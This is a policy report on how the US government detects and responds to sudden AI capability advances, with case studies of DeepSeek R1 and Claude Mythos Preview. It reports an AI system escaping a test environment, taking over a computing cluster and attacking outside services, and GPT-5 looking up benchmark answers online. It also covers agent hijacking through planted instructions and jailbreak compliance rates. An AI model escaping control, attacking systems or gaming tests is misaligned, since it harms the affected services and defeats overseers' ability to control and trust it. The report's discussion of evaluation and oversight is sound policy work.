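# How Governments Respond to Sudden Advances in AI Capability, and What the Lack of a Federal Evaluation Mandate Does to National Security Readiness

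## What a government must do when an AI system shows a new capability

AI developers do not know exactly what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it. Most of the abilities they find matter only to their customers, but occasionally one affects national security, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in common software and write code to exploit them. That ability can help a hospital repair its network or a foreign intelligence service break into it, so it matters a good deal who gets to use it first.

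Governments have long experience with urgent threats of uncertain timing, chiefly terrorism, epidemics and computer attacks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies that experience to AI by examining how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign theft of a powerful model, and a user who defeats a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. The paper notes that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI, and calls for written plans, regular drills and a clearer division of work among agencies. Readiness, in this sense, is the ability of agencies and infrastructure operators to detect, assess and defend against a new threat before anyone uses it against them.

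Responding to a new AI capability is particularly difficult for the United States. Private companies build its frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. No statute gives any federal body a standing evaluation mandate, a lasting legal duty and power to test these models. Federal staff test models' capabilities and safeguards before release, in what are called pre-deployment evaluations, but only with the companies' agreement.

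### How a capability comes to light

A capability demonstration is a release, test result or disclosure showing that an AI system can do something important that officials had not planned for. The definition depends on whether agencies had expected and prepared for the capability, not on how strong the model is.

A new capability is most visible when it arrives in a public release, because officials, companies and criminals all get the model on the same day. If the developer also publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run the model on their own machines and nobody can take it back. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. The Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models assessed it afterwards, according to the unit's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, on the website of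 NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. Most writers still call the unit CAISI, its previous name.

In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Everyone then knows that the capability exists, but defenders without access to the model cannot study it. A private disclosure, where a company tells officials about a result before publishing it, gives officials the most time to prepare. However, they have to rely on the company's account, and they can hardly warn thousands of operators without revealing the secret.

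The remaining form is an incident, in which the system does the harmful thing and people find out from the effects. An incident gives the best proof that a capability is real, but it gives no warning. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described the episode in a report that August.

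### Five tasks

In each of these situations, a government must learn of the capability, test it, decide who leads the response, act within the law, and inform those who need to defend themselves.

It is hard for a government to learn of a new capability because the developer nearly always knows first. The Institute for Progress set out the reasons in a paper on the testing centre that it wrote soon after the Mythos release. Companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret from their competitors, and therefore from everyone else. What becomes public circulates among specialists and seldom reaches the agencies. Policymakers get few briefings because few people in government can give them, and the briefings tend to be general and sanitised. One question the institute listed as unanswered, because nobody had the resources to investigate it, was whether AI systems already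 running on the government's classified networks contain flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The institute was arguing for a bigger budget for the testing centre, so it had a reason to present the gap as wide. But its point about secrecy does not depend on the budget, and its August report gives details. OpenAI published the architecture, training method and data of its model GPT-3 in 2020, and companies now disclose far less. Few laws require them to reveal how much more capable their in-house models are than the ones they sell. California and New York have disclosure laws for frontier developers, but the Institute for Progress interprets them as not requiring OpenAI to report the July break-out.

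Officials also know things that developers do not. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the testing centre and the national laboratories use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration likewise evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers. A company on its own may see that its model answers a weapons question fluently but be unable to tell whether the answer would work.

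Another reason testing is a separate task from learning is that people disagree about what a result means. The legal scholar Frazier (2026) reported in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that after Mythos, some cyber experts thought the alarm was premature, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for action. A good test can narrow such a dispute, but it takes time. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and works in steps, so testers have to try several setups before they know the model's upper limit. Then, as the Institute for Progress explained, they read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved the problem properly or by brute force, and whether the model or the test caused any failure.

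A government must decide who leads its response, and in Washington that decision has not been straightforward. In November 2025 CNAS (2025), a defence policy think tank, recommended the testing centre as the lead agency for AI risks. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and left the standards agency a consulting role. Four months later the president made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

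Next, the government must act within the law. Officials may ask a company for anything, but they need a power granted by Congress to require it. An executive order can direct agencies but cannot create new powers over private firms. Order 14409 does not attempt to do so, and its section on frontier models rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. An official who wants to hold back a release must therefore persuade the developer or find an older statute that happens to apply.

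Finally, the government must warn the people who run the threatened systems early enough and in a form they can use. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which seldom employ anyone with a security clearance. Information spreads unevenly even within government. The agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

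### The American agencies

*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, groups the bodies involved as of June 2026 under eleven headings. Seven bodies matter most in the cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Body | Its part in a response | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| The testing centre (Commerce Department) | Tests frontier models and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks | Nothing; developers take part voluntarily |
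| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects signals intelligence and oversees the security of National Security Systems, the government's classified, military and intelligence systems. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities | Nothing from developers under Order 14409 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Runs cyber defence for most civilian agencies and advises operators in 16 infrastructure sectors | Binding directives for civilian federal systems; guidance for private operators |
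| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from within the White House | Very little in its own right |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Administers export controls | A licence for a named export |
| Treasury | Helps to secure the financial sector and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds | Nothing through the clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily |
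| White House science office (Office of Science and Technology Policy) | Advises on AI policy, including the classified benchmark of models' cyber skills | Nothing; its part is advisory |

Such a list dates quickly. As Horizon observed, few people at the start of 2026 would have predicted the Treasury's role.

### Where the days go: an invented case

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 staff at an American company watch their unreleased model take control of a simulated water-treatment plant without human help. They repeat the test, argue about it and consult their lawyers. On 10 March they call the testing centre, with which the company has a voluntary agreement. Officials have had no chance to respond in the nine days since the first test.

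The centre's staff want to test the model against real control equipment, so they need the help of a national laboratory that has it. Negotiating the terms on which the laboratory may use the model takes until 17 March, and the tests take until 24 March. The tests confirm the result. The report goes to the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director. Any of them could reasonably take charge of the matter, and officials at a White House meeting on 31 March choose the Cyber Director.

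The director wants the company to hold the model back until utilities have repaired their systems. Government lawyers find no statute that would force the company to delay a release to American customers, so the director's staff negotiate, and on 5 April the company promises to wait two weeks. CISA learns of the problem that same day. Because the test report is classified, CISA's staff need until 15 April to prepare and send a version that water utilities may read.

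The whole response has taken 45 days, including seven days of testing. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a comparable model on 12 April, attackers will have the tool three days before the utilities receive the warning, even if the American company keeps its promise to wait.

The durations are made up, but the delays differ in kind and would need more than one remedy. A legal duty to report dangerous test results by a deadline would shorten the first nine days. Access terms agreed in advance would save the week before testing, and a lead agency chosen in advance would save the week after it. The last ten days have more to do with the order of the steps. Nobody told CISA until every other step was complete, although its staff could have started drafting a cautious early notice on 10 March. A statute on model testing would not fix that by itself, but the plans and drills that Wasil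 and colleagues recommended might.

### Capacity, authority and mandate

Arguments about whether an agency is "in charge" of AI often treat capacity, authority and mandate as the same thing. Capacity is staff, money, computing power and access to the models. Authority is the power to impose requirements on others. A mandate is a duty to do the job even after the president or priorities change.

The testing centre has limited capacity and no authority. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but added that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. The centre also lacks a full mandate. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* explains that its work comes from the commerce secretary and from seventeen tasks in the administration's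 2025 AI Action Plan. A later secretary or president could drop all of this work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, has real authority. It can tell a company in a private notice, called an is-informed letter, that a named export now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found two legal grounds in the letter that Anthropic received in June 2026: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the bureau impose a licence requirement by informing the exporter. But the bureau's AI work had until then centred on chips and the machines that make them, so it has to rely on someone else to judge what a model can do.

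Congress gave the Office of the National Cyber Director a mandate in 2021 but little power to enforce it. Frazier cites an early critique of the statute by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that it gave the office many functions but few powers the president did not already hold. The director's influence therefore depends on the president's confidence. Frazier wants Congress to give the office "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, the wording Congress once used to strengthen the US trade representative.

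A mandate can also fail if the government lacks the capacity to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework centred on a compulsory evaluation by the testing centre before release. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Order 14409 may also lack capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. The duties in such an order may not last, either. Some of those in Order 14409 resemble duties in President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded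 on his first day back in office.

The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, has both the duty and the power to defend the government's own secret networks. It oversees their cybersecurity and issues binding directives to everyone who owns or operates them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026). No comparable body exists for testing the AI models that might attack those networks.

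The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would make those systems a target. Officials therefore should not necessarily collect everything they can, and the benefits of any testing mandate would have to justify this risk.

The cases from January 2025 onwards involve different companies, agencies and laws, but six questions allow a fair comparison: who knew first, who tested the system, who decided what to do, under what power, how long it took, and what the government or the company published. The published information matters because a water utility or a member of Congress may have nothing else to go on.

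## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and the end of the first reporting rules

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. On the same day President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that required American developers to report on their most powerful models. Whether that order could have given the government any warning of a model like R1 depends on what it required and which developers it applied to.

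### Reporting and testing under President Biden

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. The tests covered help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

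Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce used it on 26 January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, which would also cover work planned for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). Officials could not use this power to run their own tests on a model or to delay a release, and they had to keep the companies' answers confidential.

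A separate document, National Security Memorandum 25, covered the testing. President Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. The memorandum (White House, 2024) made the testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the main point of contact for developers and gave it 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The NSA had 120 days to build rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy also had 120 days to work on tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

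The memorandum imposed duties on agencies but not on companies. The testing centre's work was voluntary and "subject to private sector cooperation". It did get some cooperation, and in December 2024 it and its British counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

Both arrangements lasted only as long as a president wanted them to. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Order 14110 as one item in a list of 78. Commerce had not finished the reporting rule meant to carry out that order. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, so the new president could have ordered another survey under the same power. Instead, three days after the revocation, he signed an order directing his advisers to review everything done under Order 14110 and write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

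The memorandum was not among the 78 items, though the same order called for a review of all of President Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days. It remained formally in force until June 2026, when the White House replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), justified the change by saying the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum asks the NSA and the director of national intelligence for standard testing methods and does not mention the Commerce Department's testing centre.

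### What R1 showed

Officials had some notice before R1's public release. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and the weights of V3, R1's base model, in late December.

DeepSeek's technical paper described how the company trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's best public reasoning model. So a Chinese company had reproduced an important American advance within months and published the method and the weights.

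DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about 5.6 million dollars and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many investors nonetheless took the figure as the full cost of a frontier model and concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

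The episode was also poor evidence about export controls, because R1 was consistent both with the view that the controls were futile and with the view that they had been too loose. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the American limits of 2022. China could buy the H800 legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

### The response in Washington and the states

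President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day the market fell. The next day, the White House press secretary said the National Security Council was looking into what it meant for national security. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to ban the app from federal devices.

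These bans addressed a real but narrow risk. The app sends whatever a user types to servers in China, which is a good reason to keep it off officials' phones. That risk has little to do with the model's capabilities. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek, and a ban on government phones does not affect what an attacker does with the weights.

The US government tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip made for that market. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in December the president announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. R1 had not changed in those months, so its capabilities are unlikely to explain the reversals.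 Trade talks with China continued throughout.

All these decisions up to the summer came before any federal agency had published a full test of the model.

### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The action plan ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025. It directed the testing centre, which had been renamed in June, to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The centre also had to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence that might come with using an adversary's models.

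Other tasks had less to do with China. The Institute for Progress grouped them as bringing AI researchers into government, developing evaluations and standards, following the field continuously, and passing on the centre's findings. The centre would also help set up a network through which banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another.

The institute pointed out in a footnote that the plan is a "should" and not a "shall". In an executive order, "shall" is an instruction from the president to an official, usually with a deadline. Order 14110 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports, and the survey went out two days before the deadline. The actions in the action plan are only recommendations, so agencies are not required to carry them out and companies are not required to take part.

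*Rapid Response to the AI Action Plan* (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025) discussed this weakness within hours of the plan's release. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress wanted to know which recommendations would become executive orders giving an agency a mandatory action and a deadline. He thought the specific items were very unlikely to happen without such orders.

That was too pessimistic, at least for DeepSeek. The testing centre published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, 69 days after the plan. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the result and credited the plan for it, which suggests that a recommendation can work well enough when officials want the evaluation. A legal duty would matter more when the result might embarrass them.

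### The federal evaluation

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

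The report came out 253 days after R1, and 184 of those days passed before the action plan publicly assigned the work to anyone. The delay somewhat understates the centre's speed, because the report also covered V3.1 and GPT-5, which both dated from August. Still, there was no official assessment of R1 to read in the spring.

NIST reprinted many of the scores in a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

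| Benchmark | R1 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |

R1 was close to the best American models on academic questions but far behind on hacking, the skill that matters most to network defenders. Comparing it with GPT-5, which came out nearly seven months later, exaggerates the gap between the United States and China in January 2025. But R1's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that a quick federal test that winter would have calmed people down, at least about cyberattacks.

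The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The centre tested agent hijacking, in which instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models did. In simulation, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

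Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", and LaHood hoped it would win support for the bill on government devices. The table is less one-sided, since V3.1 beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 12 percentage points at repairing software.

The developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes models with the safeguards removed, and so has a stake in the reputation of open weights. One of the complaints, that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open models, is wrong because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. The centre did leave out models from Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral, which would have helped to show whether weak safeguards are particular to Chinese models or common among open ones.

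Hartford also objected, correctly, that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks. But developers can train on public questions or choose the ones on which their model does well. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that V4 Pro looked about equal to American models two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked. On a set that the centre had fixed in advance, which included unpublished tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

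The 94% jailbreak figure needs the most careful interpretation because it matters to a business building a customer service tool on R1-0528 but hardly at all to a determined attacker. An attacker can run open weights on their own machine and retrain the model to drop its safeguards, or use an existing uncensored model like those Hartford makes.

Two of the comparisons have since weakened. NIST later found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 Cybench exercises by looking up answers online, while R1 had solved none that way. Discounting all three would reduce GPT-5's lead by at most 7.5 percentage points. The cost comparison has weakened more. In 2025 the centre found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was later cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

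### Would the old rules have helped?

There is a strong case that the reporting rules could not have reached DeepSeek. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explained that Commerce's proposed rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", and DeepSeek was a Chinese company working in China. Order 14110 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines. Those rules were also unfinished in January 2025, and DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips.

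Even an American company could have trained R1 without crossing the computing threshold. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, meaning a word or part of a word, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1 was small by comparison. Three months earlier, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) had questioned the use of computing thresholds. Commerce could have lowered the threshold, but it would have had to guess how much efficiency would improve.

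The testing memorandum is the better argument for the old arrangement. Nobody needs a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. The memorandum was still in force when R1 came out, and the NSA's deadline for building its rapid cyber tests fell a month later, on 21 February 2025. Officials who wanted to assess R1 early had the instructions they needed, and any classified tests they ran have stayed secret. But the memorandum set no deadline for testing a foreign model already on the internet, and the testing centre's target applied to models that companies agreed to share before release. A standing duty to test important open-weight models as they appear would have covered R1, whatever happened to the reporting rules.

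The centre has since come closer to doing this routinely. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking the month it was released, and NIST lists further assessments of Chinese models up to GLM-5.3, released in August 2026.

The revocation limited what the government could learn about American companies more than what it could learn about DeepSeek. Order 14110 had required American companies to report their own test results on a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Those reports would have given officials little information about R1, but officials needed exactly those kinds of results for Claude Mythos Preview fifteen months later.

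## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the agencies without access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, largely without human help. The federal reporting rules were no longer in force, but Anthropic briefed several agencies before the announcement. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not get the model for another two months.

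### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

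Anthropic chose the members itself, mainly from organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was a sensible start, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update gains, including federal agencies. But a Windows fix does little for a water utility with an old control system, or for a department that wrote its own software for paying benefits. Anthropic named no government agency among the members, though it said it was discussing the model with US officials.

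Anthropic hoped to release models this capable more widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. In October 2026 it instead began moving Glasswing's members into its own expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

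### How large the advance was

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and check its suspicions. They assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

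One of the flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When a computer sends data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could pick a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. The code then treated one number as both below the gap and above everything received, so it deleted the only gap, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way, and the flaw had been there for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost less than 20,000 dollars in total and produced several dozen other findings.

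The bigger change was in exploitation. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, but Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

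These were the developer's own results, and outsiders could check few of them in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some findings, which keep the details secret but will let anyone confirm later that the company had them at the time. It also hired experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, also found an improvement over earlier models.

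The most useful outside check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use by early May, was about three months ahead.

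Epoch AI was less sure about the model's skill at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also searching much harder, partly with free credits from Anthropic, and there was no good benchmark to separate the model's skill from the effect of the extra spending.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether Mythos was better than earlier tools. Mozilla had already fixed 22 security bugs in its Firefox browser after scanning it with Opus 4.6. Mythos then found 271 more, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical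 gain in discovery probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

The distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them affects how much the agencies lost by waiting. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained that exploitation had most concerned Anthropic in its internal tests, so the case for a restricted release rests on the ability for which the evidence is stronger. An agency that wants to clean up its own code mainly needs to find vulnerabilities, and Mythos had less of an advantage at this over models the agency could already get.

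Officials had some reason to expect a model like this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to sophisticated cyber skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The timing of the leap in the ability to exploit flaws was harder to predict. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

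### The "supply chain risk" dispute

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court when the company announced Mythos. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said that those terms were too vague and that the company was not a reliable partner. It declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to remove the company's software from their defence work. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months, as Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reports.

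The courts treated these measures differently. In March a judge blocked the ban on government use of Anthropic's technology, finding the ban "arbitrary and capricious", a legal term for an official decision made without adequate reasons (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026). In the week of the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while the case over it continued. Anthropic therefore could not win Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

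Civilian agencies were still in an awkward position. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies buy and use technology, had issued a directive against using Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that at the end of April the White House was still reading companies possible guidance that might reverse the directive. A department's technology chief who adopted Mythos that month would have been relying on a court order that might not last and going against the president's known wishes.

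Officials disagreed about Anthropic. One told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted the company's models, citing the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid. Another accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, but accepted that the government should evaluate every model.

### The response in April and May

An Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the company had briefed senior officials across the government, including staff at CISA and the testing centre, on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. Bloomberg's report, published in the Miami Herald as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, places those briefings before the limited release, so CISA knew about the model before the public did.

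The Treasury acted fastest. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they summoned the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury, and many were already in Washington for another meeting. The officials also urged the banks to use the model to look for their own weaknesses. Only banks that Anthropic had given access could do that, and the only bank among Glasswing's named partners was JPMorganChase, whose chief executive could not attend the meeting at the Treasury.

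Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had made wider release depend on better safeguards and had not mentioned government approval. If Anthropic did agree to this, the government was relying on the company's goodwill.

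In the days after the release, the White House also set up an interagency task force, which the Institute for Progress described as hasty. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held meetings to prepare for the effects of Mythos and similar models.

On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed officials at Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that the government was working on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies" and that officials could expect more information in the coming weeks. Three days later a spokesperson for OMB, where Barbaccia works, told Nextgov/FCW that the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way. The statements don't strictly conflict, because the email never promised access, but an official who read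 both would have had little idea what to do next.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House the same day as OMB's statement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

By the end of the month the White House was also trying to decide which private companies could have the model. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of roughly 120, and the administration objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic disputed the shortage, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

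The security concern was reasonable, because every new member is another place from which someone could steal access. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, was troubled by how the White House reached its decision. He wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* on 4 May that it had used no formal process and had no particular legal authority, and that the result was "basically a licensing regime".

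Ball also saw a conflict of interest, because software companies nearly always want to fix the flaws in their products, while governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying. A government that controls access to a tool like Mythos may therefore share it more slowly than defenders need. Ball proposed that the testing centre, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies set a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, no lower than the level of the best open-weight model. Holding back a model makes little sense if anybody can download one that is at least as capable.

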